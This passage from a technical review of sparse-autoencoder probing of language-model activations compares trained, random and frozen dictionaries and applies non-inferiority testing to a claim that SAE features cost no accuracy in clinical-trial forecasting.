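Going from one latent to five adds three to five points, and so does raising L0 from about 20 to about 200 in the smallest dictionary. In the largest dictionary, the same change in L0 adds seven points or more. The largest dictionary does three to four points worse than the smallest at an L0 of about 20, but the difference nearly disappears at about 200. This fits the arithmetic above, because at the same L0, the average latent in a larger dictionary is active less often.

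Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, revises the code repeatedly for each activation, much as FISTA does. At its largest trained size, about 524,000 latents, it scored 78.9% with one latent, compared with 77.4% for the best SAE trained on the same amount of data. With five latents, BeFOND scored 81.7%, the best such SAE 81.4%, and a Gemma Scope SAE 81.8%. As with cosine scoring, the advantage shrinks as k grows. Better dictionaries may therefore mainly concentrate the same information in fewer latents rather than preserve more of it.

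The comparison does not include a dense probe, so it shows what a longer list adds but not how much accuracy the SAE loses.

### The full code on SAEBench

At the other end of the range, Yin and colleagues fitted probes for Pythia-160m that could use every latent. These probes averaged about 93.7% accuracy on SAEBench's eight text-classification datasets. For the original SAE, accuracy ranged from 87.98% on Amazon product categories to 99.96% on identifying the language of parliamentary speeches.

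Barin-Pacela and colleagues report the nearest dense baselines, 92.2% for the smaller Pythia-70M and 95.6% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. A score of 93.7% for a model of intermediate size is therefore about what we would expect if the SAE reduced accuracy only slightly, but a one-point loss could easily go unnoticed in such an indirect comparison.

Delisle and Tan's probes on 20 latents of a Pythia-160M SAE scored 80.9% on a news dataset, while Yin and colleagues report 94.2% on the same dataset with the full code. These scores are not directly comparable and do not continue the curves above, because Delisle and Tan's task was to choose among four topics, while Yin and colleagues used yes-or-no tasks.

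### One concept in several latents

An SAE can spread one concept over several latents through splitting or absorption. In splitting, each latent covers a recognisable part of the concept. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". Neither latent alone detects the letter well, but a probe with k = 2 can combine them. Chanin and colleagues therefore detect splitting by looking for a large rise in F1 when the probe gets one more latent.

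Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent seems to cover every case. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and took the activation at the word. They trained a dense probe for each letter and compared it with the SAE latent whose encoder weights were closest to it in direction. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the dense probes. In one SAE, the best latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81, and "short" was among the words it missed.

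SAE training rewards absorption. Let a and b be orthogonal unit vectors, where a is the direction for "starts with S" and b is the direction for everything else about "short", and let the activation for the word be a + b. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs two active latents, with values that add up to 2. If the "short" latent has the direction (a + b)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but absorption uses fewer latents and has a smaller sparsity penalty. The code for other words beginning with S does not change.

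Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with four concepts. The SAE learned one latent for each concept when the concepts occurred independently. But when a specific concept occurred only together with a general one, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific concept's latent.

They also tested whether the model uses the absorbed information. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

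Splitting and absorption should produce different accuracy curves. Suppose a general latent is active on 80% of the words that begin with S, and 20 specific latents each absorb another 1%. A probe then finds 80% of the words with one latent, 81% with two, and all of them with 21. If the concept had instead split by capitalisation, two latents would be enough. Absorption would produce a long, slow rise like the one from 20 to 100 latents in Delisle and Tan's results, but broad labels such as "positive review" could too.

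Matryoshka SAEs, one attempted remedy, are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first few thousand latents alone, then from a larger set that includes them, and so on. The smallest set has little room for a latent about one word, so it should keep the general concept. In *SAEBench* (2025), these SAEs did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts from one another. But Vafaii and colleagues found almost no difference between Matryoshka SAEs and a standard alternative on the 113 tasks. With one latent, the gap was at most 0.2 points.

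The choice of layer can also make a single latent score poorly. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the 113-task study, noted that a model might represent a concept with a few clean directions at one layer but not at the layer under test. Unlike a k-sparse probe, a dense probe can make up for this by combining many weak signals. One of the study's researchers agreed in principle but expected the effect to be small.

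### Latents that miss a paraphrase

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and measured how often latents active on the original were no longer active on the paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three limits on the number of active latents, and looked separately at rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations).

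Rare latents stayed active 64.5% of the time with a limit of 32 active latents, 59.1% with a limit of 64, and 49.7% with a limit of 128. Dictionary size made little difference. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, reducing the squared error in the largest dictionary from 1.35 to 0.89.

Huang and colleagues trace the failures mainly to the cutoff between the latents a TopK SAE keeps and those it sets to zero. As the number of latents kept rises, the scores on either side of the cutoff get closer, so a small change in the activation can push a latent below it. Latents closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. This differs from absorption because the latent that replaces another can be unrelated to it.

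The failures do not necessarily mean that a higher limit makes a probe less reliable. Some latents respond to particular words, so they should stop being active when those words change. A higher limit also admits weak activations that a lower one would set to zero, and these may account for much of the decline. A probe that uses the latents' values can give weak activations little weight, but a probe that uses only whether each latent is active treats them the same as strong ones.

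Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training term that keeps the original latents ranked above their competitors after paraphrasing. On new texts, rare latents stayed active 8.8 percentage points more often, and reconstruction changed little.

### Why probes and readers prefer different values of L0

A larger L0 lets the SAE represent weaker concepts and makes each latent active on more examples. Both effects help a probe, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that a larger L0 and a larger k tend to help across their datasets. Vafaii and colleagues chose the L0 of one type of SAE by its single-latent accuracy, which gave values from 400 to 800, depending on dictionary size.

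The extra activity often makes latents harder for a person to interpret. Chanin and colleagues found that at a low L0, first-letter latents are usually right when they are active but miss many words. At a high L0, they miss fewer words but are also active on many with the wrong first letter. F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the results varied by letter. Park and colleagues found the same conflict in their search experiment, where more active latents improved the ranking of passages but lowered the readability score.

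The conflict becomes extreme when L0 approaches the number of entries in the activation. For an activation with 768 entries, one can build an "SAE" without training by giving each entry two latents, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. This code has 1,536 latents, at most 768 of them active, and reconstructs every activation exactly, so a linear probe on it can do everything a linear probe on the dense activation can. But each latent is just the positive or negative part of one neuron, so it is no easier to interpret than the neuron itself.

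Trained SAEs can end up in a similar position. Yin and colleagues evaluated public TopK and JumpReLU SAEs for Pythia-160m, whose activations have 768 entries. With about 640 latents active per token (the L0), replacing the activations with reconstructions raised the next-token loss by at most 0.010. But only 2% to 26% of the latents were ever active on the test text, which is roughly 950 to 1,700 latents even in a dictionary of 65,536. A typical latent in this group is therefore active on roughly a third to two-thirds of all tokens, which makes it unlikely to stand for a specific concept.

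The ratio of L0 to the activation's dimension seems to matter more than L0 itself. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, and at an L0 of about 640, between 58% and nearly 100% of the latents in its SAEs were active at some point. The collapse can be avoided even at a high ratio. Yin and colleagues' fine-tuning, which includes a term that revives unused latents, brought all 4,096 latents of one Pythia SAE back into use at the same L0, but they did not test whether people could interpret those latents.

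### Measuring accuracy and readability together

To separate the accuracy lost by using an SAE from the accuracy lost by keeping the probe readable, researchers could train SAEs on the same activations with L0 values ranging from about 16 to nearly the activation's dimension. For each SAE, they would fit probes on 1, 2, 5, 20, 100 and all of the latents, once using the latents' values and once using only whether each latent is active. A probe on the dense activations with the same pooling would be the baseline. They would also score the readability of the latents each probe uses, weighting each latent by its influence on the probe's predictions.

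Delisle and Tan's experiments come fairly close to measuring how sparsity and readability trade against accuracy. They had one language model describe latents from the same SAEs they probed, and another predict from the descriptions where those latents would be active. But they ran these tests at only one L0, and they scored randomly chosen latents and those most important for next-token prediction, instead of the ones their probes selected.

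The results also show that a readability score depends on which models are used to measure it. For the most important latents in GPT-2, the AUC was 0.47 when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model made the predictions, and 0.67 when the two models swapped roles. A convincing test would therefore need several models, and preferably some people.

Readability can also improve with little change in accuracy. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the SAE's input, the lower of those two scores rose from 0.47 to 0.73, while the accuracy of probes on 20 latents changed by only 0.3 points. A trade-off curve measured on one kind of SAE may therefore not apply to other kinds, and a better training method might shift it.

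## What random and untrained dictionaries show

Probes can predict labels well even from codes built from random directions. High probe accuracy on an SAE's code is therefore not enough to show that the SAE has found the concepts behind those labels. That conclusion also needs a comparison with an untrained dictionary.

### Why random directions keep information

The untrained code that gives each neuron two latents works equally well with random directions. Draw as many random directions r₁, r₂, … as the activation has entries, and give each one two latents, max(rᵢ·x, 0) and max(−rᵢ·x, 0). The difference between the two is rᵢ·x. Random directions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so the weights w of any dense probe are some combination Σ cᵢrᵢ, and

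w·x = Σ cᵢ(rᵢ·x).

A full-code probe can therefore copy any dense probe exactly. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, 4,608 random latents are enough. If a full-code probe on a wide code matches a dense probe, that is weak evidence that the latents are meaningful.

But half of these latents are active at a time, and an SAE keeps far fewer. Keeping only the largest values loses information, and the amount lost depends on the data. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020), a theoretical study of random expansions inspired by animals' sensory systems, notes that when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, the error can vary greatly with the sparsifying method.

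The general theory offers little reassurance about SAEs because it requires the width of the code to grow exponentially with the number of entries in the input, as Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) point out in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*. They also compared random expansions with learned ones on 73 classification and 48 regression tasks from OpenML, a public collection of datasets, with more encouraging results. Learning helped most when the expansion was narrow, and the advantage disappeared at the greatest widths they tried. But the inputs were not network activations, and SAEs are usually much sparser than the codes in the paper's main sparsity comparison, which kept up to a tenth of their entries. For example, an SAE with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 keeps about 0.2%.

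Picking the best few latents from a very large dictionary can also give a respectable score by luck, even if the dictionary has learned nothing. Suppose the activations are normally distributed with equal variance in all 2,304 dimensions, and the label depends on which side of the centre an activation lies along one direction. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the label's direction. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09, and a probe on it is right only 53% of the time. If nearly all the variation instead lies within 50 dimensions, the best cosine rises to about 0.55 and the accuracy to 69%. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, and the calculation ignores sparsity, but real activations do vary much more in some directions than in others.

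### A test with 3,200 known directions

The main evidence on random dictionaries comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the true concept directions. They drew 3,200 of these directions at random in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. BatchTopK keeps the highest-scoring latents across a whole batch of activations instead of a fixed number for each one. They measured recovery by the cosine between each true direction and the closest dictionary direction.

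When all the concepts were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 directions had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, where some concepts were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones.

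The recovery rate of 7% to 9% counts every concept equally, regardless of how often it is active. The most common concepts in this test appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The most common 7% to 9% of concepts account for roughly 50% to 60% of all the times a concept is active. An SAE that recovered only these would be useless for labels that depend on rare concepts but might do well on many others.

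The test is also hard. By the rough rule from compressed sensing, finding 20 active concepts among 3,200 takes about 20 × ln(160) ≈ 100 dimensions, multiplied by an unknown constant. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a constant of 2 in simulations, which would raise the requirement to about 200. With only 100 dimensions, even a method that knew the true directions might often pick the wrong concepts. However, TopK succeeded when the concepts were equally common, so an SAE could learn the directions in that case.

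Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark whose concepts are correlated and partly arranged in hierarchies. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between true and learned directions was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, got better results on the same benchmark. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs using the benchmark's recommended settings, and their average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The two studies match directions differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but training settings may explain some of the failures.

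### Frozen baselines on real activations

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps random dictionary directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move each dictionary direction, but only as long as its cosine with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or higher. The encoder learns freely.
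- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained all the versions on 500 million tokens of web text. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 latents. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The probing columns give accuracy on SAEBench's text-classification tasks, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without affecting others, for example moving Paris to Japan while keeping its language French.

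| Version | Explained variance | Probe on 1 latent | Probe on 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, as scored by language models. Some of the partly random SAEs had latents for quite abstract ideas such as deadlines and future events.

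The summary reports the best baseline score for each measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse at causal editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which reaches only 0.66 on probing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure.

"Match" also overstates how well the baselines do when probes use five latents. The best baseline gets 20.3% of the examples wrong and the trained SAE 15.1%, so the baseline makes about a third more errors. At layer 19, the error rate is 17.1% for the best BatchTopK baseline and 10.0% for the trained SAE. The gap is smaller at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where the baseline's error rate is 15.2% and the trained SAE's is 12.6%.

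### How random are the baselines?

A k-sparse probe reads the code z, which depends only on the encoder, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder learns to choose well from a large set of random directions.

The frozen decoder in the table also reflects the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same pattern of variation as real activations. The directions therefore tend to point where activations vary most. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430 and single-latent accuracy from 0.692 to 0.669.

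The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction d of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6v,

where v is any direction of length 1 at right angles to r. Training can choose v, so a latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any concept, about 30 times the typical value for a random direction. Groups of latents can do better still. If ten latents all point v at the same concept and are equally active, their random parts mostly cancel, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with the concept's direction.

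Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that at least one soft-frozen latent can exactly match a given concept. This calculation does not rule out partial matches or matches by groups of latents.

This freedom helps explain the good reconstructions more than the probing scores. The team tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which cut the free part from 0.6 to about 0.31. Explained variance then fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but single-latent accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637.

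The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for probing because it fixes the direction each latent responds to and leaves only the thresholds to learn. With uniformly random encoder weights, it kept 61% to 80% of the trained SAE's above-chance accuracy, depending on the model, layer, SAE design and whether the probe used one latent or five. Random encoder directions can therefore provide most of the above-chance accuracy of these small probes, but training adds a substantial amount.

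The team also made one comparison using fully random SAEs as the baseline. They looked at the pictures that activated latents in trained and random SAEs for CLIP, a model that processes images. Some trained latents at two layers had clearer themes than the random ones, while many at two other layers were just as hard to interpret. The team judged this by eye and did not use probes.

### Noise and a softer conclusion

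Small gaps in single-latent accuracy are hard to interpret. Chanin reran SAEBench's evaluations on an unchanged SAE and estimated that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is below that threshold. With five latents the threshold is 0.012, and the gap of 0.052 at layer 12 is well above it.

Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs and tested the differences for significance. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 single-latent comparisons. The other nine are better described as inconclusive than as matches, because a non-significant result from three runs doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good.

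Chanin's synthetic tests also suggest that probing scores reflect dictionary quality. Among SAEs trained on data with known concepts, those that recovered the concepts' directions better tended to have higher probing scores, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving concepts the SAE had room for. But the scores were already near their ceiling with 16 latents, where almost every trained SAE identified single concepts with over 99% accuracy even though their dictionaries differed a lot in quality.

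Korznikov and colleagues have since narrowed their conclusion. The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggested that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised version, they conclude that existing metrics cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs. Their results support the narrower claim much better.

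### A dictionary from the output matrix

A dictionary made without SAE training doesn't have to be random. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, built one from a language model's unembedding matrix, which has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model uses each row to score its token as a candidate for the next token.

Their method keeps only whether each number is positive or negative:

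1. Take a token's row and find the tokens with the most similar pattern of signs.
2. Split these neighbours into groups that agree on particular entries. For "France", one group contains names for Paris and another contains other countries.
3. Store each group as a list of entries with the expected sign of each. This list plays the role of a latent.
4. To read an activation, subtract an average activation and calculate the share of listed entries that have the expected sign.

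They applied this to Gemma 3-4B and merged the groups into 16,000 concepts, about as many as the 16,384 latents in the Gemma Scope SAE they used for comparison. They averaged the values over each document and fitted k-sparse probes on four of SAEBench's eight datasets. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Latents used | Trained SAE | Unembedding dictionary | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
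| 1 | 89.1% | 83.7% | 92% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 92.1% | 97% |
| 20 | 94.9% | 94.5% | 99% |
| 50 | 94.4% | 94.6% | 100% |

The gap in the first row is larger than the 92% makes it look, because the unembedding dictionary makes about 50% more errors than the SAE. By 50 latents the gap is gone. Nalagatla and colleagues explain that their concepts are groups of related words, so no single concept stands for "sports article", but a probe can add up many sports words. An SAE latent can represent the whole topic.

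The result holds at three of the four layers tested. The exception is layer 5, where the unembedding dictionary was still 3.2 points behind with 50 latents, perhaps because early activations have less in common with the model's output. The choice of average in the fourth step also matters. On two datasets, averaging over running text instead of isolated tokens cut the single-latent gap from 5.9 points to 1.8.

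Nalagatla and colleagues call their method training-free because it needs no training beyond the language model's own, but that training shaped the unembedding matrix, so the dictionary contains a lot of learned structure. When they ran a related version of the method on randomly initialised models, it detected at most 11 of 175 test concepts. Their comparison with the SAE therefore suggests that someone probing with 50 latents may not need to train a separate dictionary, but it doesn't suggest that any random dictionary would be good enough.

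They compared signs with dense activations on one task, detecting toxic text. A simple classifier that counted signs scored between 0.90 and 0.93 at the best layer of each of eight models, and a linear probe on the activations scored between 0.91 and 0.95. The sign classifier used no SAE or dictionary, but the result shows that a probe can ignore the sizes of the entries and lose little accuracy.

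### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another check trains the SAE as usual but randomises the language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues note in their survey that random SAE parts and random models test different sources of apparent interpretability. If an SAE finds readable latents in a model that has learned nothing, those latents must reflect the text or the model's architecture.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studies TopK SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compares the trained models with versions from the start of training and versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers of a similar size. In another control, each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so the model could not detect repeated words.

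In many settings, the SAEs for trained and random models had similar reconstruction and interpretability scores. The gap in interpretability was wider for the small models than for the large ones. In the control, interpretability was close to chance.

One possible reason is that random layers preserve sparse structure already present in the text. If an input is a sparse sum Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse code z but a different dictionary, WD. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

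Latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues take this wider range as a sign of more abstract concepts. They say their results do not show that SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned. A commenter on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but thought the automatic description method explained part of them.

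Heap and colleagues did not train probes to predict labels, but latents for individual words could be enough for many common probing tasks. Pooling these latents over a document effectively gives a list of its words, from which a probe can often identify a news article's topic or a text's language. A high score on such tasks therefore doesn't have to reflect anything the language model has learned.

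### Gain from training and loss from the activation

A random dictionary and a dense probe answer separate questions about the same SAE:

- gain from training the dictionary = A(trained code) − A(random code)
- loss from using the SAE = A(dense) − A(trained code)

How much accuracy an SAE loses relative to the dense activations does not determine how much it gains over a random dictionary, or vice versa. Suppose a dense probe is 95% accurate. If probes on the trained and random codes are also 95% accurate, the SAE loses no accuracy, but training it did not help on this task. If the trained code gives 85% and the random one 70%, training adds 15 points, but the trained code is still 10 points below the dense activations.

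The main comparison with the frozen baselines measures the gain from training when a probe uses one or five latents. It includes no probe on the dense activations or on all of the SAE's latents, so it cannot show whether the trained SAE lost information. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' dense probe reached 95.6% on SAEBench with the same language model, compared with 84.9% for a probe on five of the trained SAE's latents, but most of that difference could come from limiting the probe to five latents.

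The size of a trained dictionary's predictive gain over a random one does not establish whether its latents are meaningful. Principal components also come from the data and could easily predict better than random directions, even though each may mix many concepts. A gain of zero is also inconclusive, because a probe on the full code can reach the same accuracy whether or not the latents are readable. The comparison is still useful in applied work such as Shen's clinical-trial research, which includes a random dictionary. If the random code predicts as well as the trained one, the justification for training an SAE has to be that its latents are easier to read.

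## How to test a claim of no cost

An SAE loses no accuracy only if its features predict as well as the dense activations, so beating a random dictionary or another SAE cannot establish this. Shen claims it for clinical-trial forecasts, writing that "the SAE basis costs no accuracy", and gives enough detail to check the claim.

### Predicting how clinical trials end

SAE-Audit has five yes-or-no tasks, all based on a trial's protocol as registered before the trial starts: predicting whether the trial will stop early, have serious adverse events, have any participants drop out, last more than about a year and a half, and enrol more than 153 people. For the first four tasks, Shen trained probes on 6,000 trials and tested them on 1,000. For the fifth, there were 1,129 training trials and 995 test trials.

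Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes the first 3,000 characters of the protocol, and a public SAE from Goodfire turns its layer-19 activations into 65,536 latents per token. A language model proposed names for 11,082 of these latents. For each one, a second language model received only the name and twelve new passages, and had to pick out the six on which the latent was active. A name passed if it led to at most one mistake, or to two of the same kind. Shen calls the 1,772 latents whose names passed "concepts".

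Shen then built two kinds of probe. The concept probe reads the first 512 tokens of a protocol and records only whether each concept is present. A concept counts as present if its latent ranks in the top 24 on any of those tokens. To predict early stopping, the probe uses 162 concepts. Each concept that is present multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so a person can check the whole calculation. For one study of rectal cancer, criteria about tumour stage and about earlier treatment each multiplied the odds of early termination by 1.25. Three other concepts multiplied them by 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78, and the remaining 30 together multiplied them by 1.92. The resulting odds were 1.06, a probability of 52%, and the trial did stop early.

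The second probe, which Shen calls auxiliary, uses each named latent's maximum value, its average value and the share of tokens on which it is active, measured over up to 1,024 tokens. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, sets the number of latents and the strength of the penalty. The five largest contributions make up only 2–3% of a prediction, compared with 38% for the concept probe on early stopping. Shen says the auxiliary probe's predictions cannot be explained.

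The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. MedCPT is a model that turns medical text into a single vector for literature search. Shen reports no dense score for dropout, where the auxiliary probe reached 67.0 and the concept probe 64.9.

| Task | SAE latents, continuous | Dense activations | Difference [95% interval] | MedCPT embeddings | SAE concepts, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| completion | 69.3 | 70.4 | −1.1 [−3.7, +1.5] | 65.0 | 64.8 |
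| duration | 76.2 | 74.4 | +1.9 [−0.4, +4.1] | 73.0 | 74.3 |
| adverse events | 80.3 | 81.0 | −0.7 [−2.6, +1.3] | 75.8 | 75.6 |
| sample size | 74.1 | 72.1 | +2.0 [−0.5, +4.4] | 67.4 | 64.0 |

The concepts can also serve as evidence for a separate chatbot model. When Shen told deepseek-v4-flash which concepts a protocol contained and how past trials with them had ended, its balanced accuracy rose by 9.6 to 12.0 points, depending on the task. Reversing the direction of the evidence lowered balanced accuracy by 14.1 points on average. The concepts are clearly informative, but these results don't show whether they are as informative as the activations.

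### What the intervals rule out

Shen's intervals come from a paired bootstrap. The method draws test trials at random, allowing repeats, until the draw is as large as the test set. It scores both probes on that draw and subtracts one score from the other. After many draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Many trials are easy for both probes or hard for both, and scoring the probes on the same trials lets this shared variation cancel in the subtraction. For completion, treating the two scores as independent would widen the interval from ±2.6 points to about ±4.

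All four intervals include zero, and Shen concludes that the latents match the dense activations. But as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a non-significant difference shows only that the data lack strong evidence of a difference. The completion result is compatible with anything from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 3.7, or about 37 more wrong forecasts per thousand trials. A test on very few examples would often give an interval that includes zero even if the SAE lost predictive information.

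Medical statisticians use a standard method for this problem called non-inferiority testing. They choose a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and require the whole 95% interval for the loss to lie below it. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets out this rule. A treatment whose true loss equals the margin would wrongly pass 2.5% of the time.

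With a margin of 2 points, the SAE passes on duration and sample size, where the lower bounds of the intervals are −0.4 and −0.5. It does not pass on completion or adverse events, where the lower bounds are −3.7 and −2.6. Those two results are inconclusive because the intervals include both losses of more than 2 points and small gains.

Tomek and colleagues describe a two-sided version that uses a 90% interval to test whether two methods are practically equal. Duration and sample size would fail that test because the SAE might be more than 2 points better. A claim of no cost concerns only losses, so the one-sided test fits it better. A real loss can still pass a 2-point margin if it is small, such as a difference of −0.5 [−0.9, −0.1] measured on a very large test set.

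The claim is better supported for the average over the four tasks, where the continuous latents lead by 0.5 points. If the errors on the four test sets are independent, the 95% interval for that average is about −0.6 to +1.7, well within the margin.

More test data could settle the other two tasks. If the probes were truly equal, they would need about 3,500 test trials for completion and 1,900 for adverse events to have an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. The benchmarks contain enough trials, since Shen used 1,000 of the 3,548 adverse-event test trials and left more than 36,000 completion trials from the training set unused.

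### Where a margin comes from

Shen did not set a margin, and 2 points is only an illustration. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages choosing a margin after seeing the results, because it is hard to show that the results did not influence the choice. It also says that turning a failed test of superiority into a test of non-inferiority is rarely acceptable. SAE researchers could easily make this switch if they set out to beat dense probes, failed, and then reported that the SAE loses no predictive information.

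The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) limits the margin to at most the established drug's whole advantage over a placebo, and the margin is usually smaller. For an SAE, the dense probe takes the place of the established drug, and an alternative that takes little compute takes the place of the placebo. MedCPT is a reasonable choice for that alternative. The table shows what would happen if the SAE had to keep at least half of the dense probe's lead over MedCPT.

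| Task | Dense probe's lead over MedCPT | Margin (half the lead) | Lower end of the SAE's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| completion | 5.4 | 2.7 | −3.7 |
| duration | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| adverse events | 5.2 | 2.6 | −2.6 |
| sample size | 4.7 | 2.35 | −0.5 |

On duration, a 2-point margin is larger than the dense probe's entire lead, so an SAE could pass after losing everything the language model's activations add. Shen's SAE also passes the stricter margin on duration, but it still fails on completion and is right at the margin on adverse events. A proper test would estimate the leads from separate data and allow for their uncertainty, which would make the margins smaller.

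Setting the margin as a fraction of a lead is not enough to justify it, because someone still has to decide what the lost accuracy would mean in practice. Readability should not be a reason to widen the margin either. The European Medicines Agency does not let companies use an assumed advantage, such as fewer side effects, to justify a wider margin for effectiveness. They have to demonstrate the advantage separately. Someone may well accept a 4-point loss in accuracy to get a readable classifier, but that preference does not support a claim that nothing was lost.

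### The cost of a readable prediction

The claim of no cost concerns the auxiliary probe, but the explanations come from the concept probe. The concept probe scores lower than the dense activations by 5.6 points on completion, 0.1 on duration, 5.4 on adverse events and 8.1 on sample size, an average of 4.8. Shen gives no intervals for these differences, but three of them are probably too large to be due to chance.

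The SAE alone cannot be responsible for this loss, because the continuous probe uses the same SAE and averages half a point more than the dense one. The drop comes between the two SAE probes, which differ in several ways:

- The concept probe for most tasks can use only 1,600 latents, those with names that passed the test and describe clinical content.
- It reduces each latent to present or absent, while the auxiliary probe has three numbers for each.
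- Shen fixed its penalty in advance for most tasks, and limited it to 40 concepts for sample size.
- It reads 512 tokens. At the usual four characters per token, that is about two-thirds of the text. For adverse events and duration, the missing part often includes details of the study's design, which come last.

The classification threshold may also account for some of the loss. For adverse events, Shen set the threshold at the median training score, so the concept probe predicts them for about half of the trials, although 67% have them. Even a perfect ranking would then have a balanced accuracy of only about 87%. Reporting AUC as well would show how much of the loss comes from the ranking.

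Changing these things one at a time would show how much each contributes to the loss of accuracy. If the longer text recovered most of the lost accuracy, Shen could have a more accurate probe that is just as readable. If binarisation were the main cause, accuracy would conflict with the simple explanations.

The names also need a second test, because some could have passed by chance. Each of the 11,082 latents had two names, and if the second language model had guessed by coin flip, about 1% of the names, or about 230, would have passed. Shen later had new names written for the 162 latents in the completion probe and tested them on separate protocols. Only 46% passed, and 25% passed a harder test that included weak activations.

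The explanations reflect what the probe uses. Deleting the passages an explanation cited for a completion forecast changed the probe's prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages of similar length. When two chatbots explained their own forecasts, the ratios were 1.4 and 1.2.

### Reporting both scores

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained detectors of AI-written text on SAE latents from Gemma-2-2B, then again on only the readable latents, those whose descriptions predicted their activity well. The table compares the AUCs of the unrestricted and readable classifiers on familiar data and on two test sets from different sources.

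| Detector | Familiar data | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| counts of grammar and style features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned as a detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| public SAE, all latents | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
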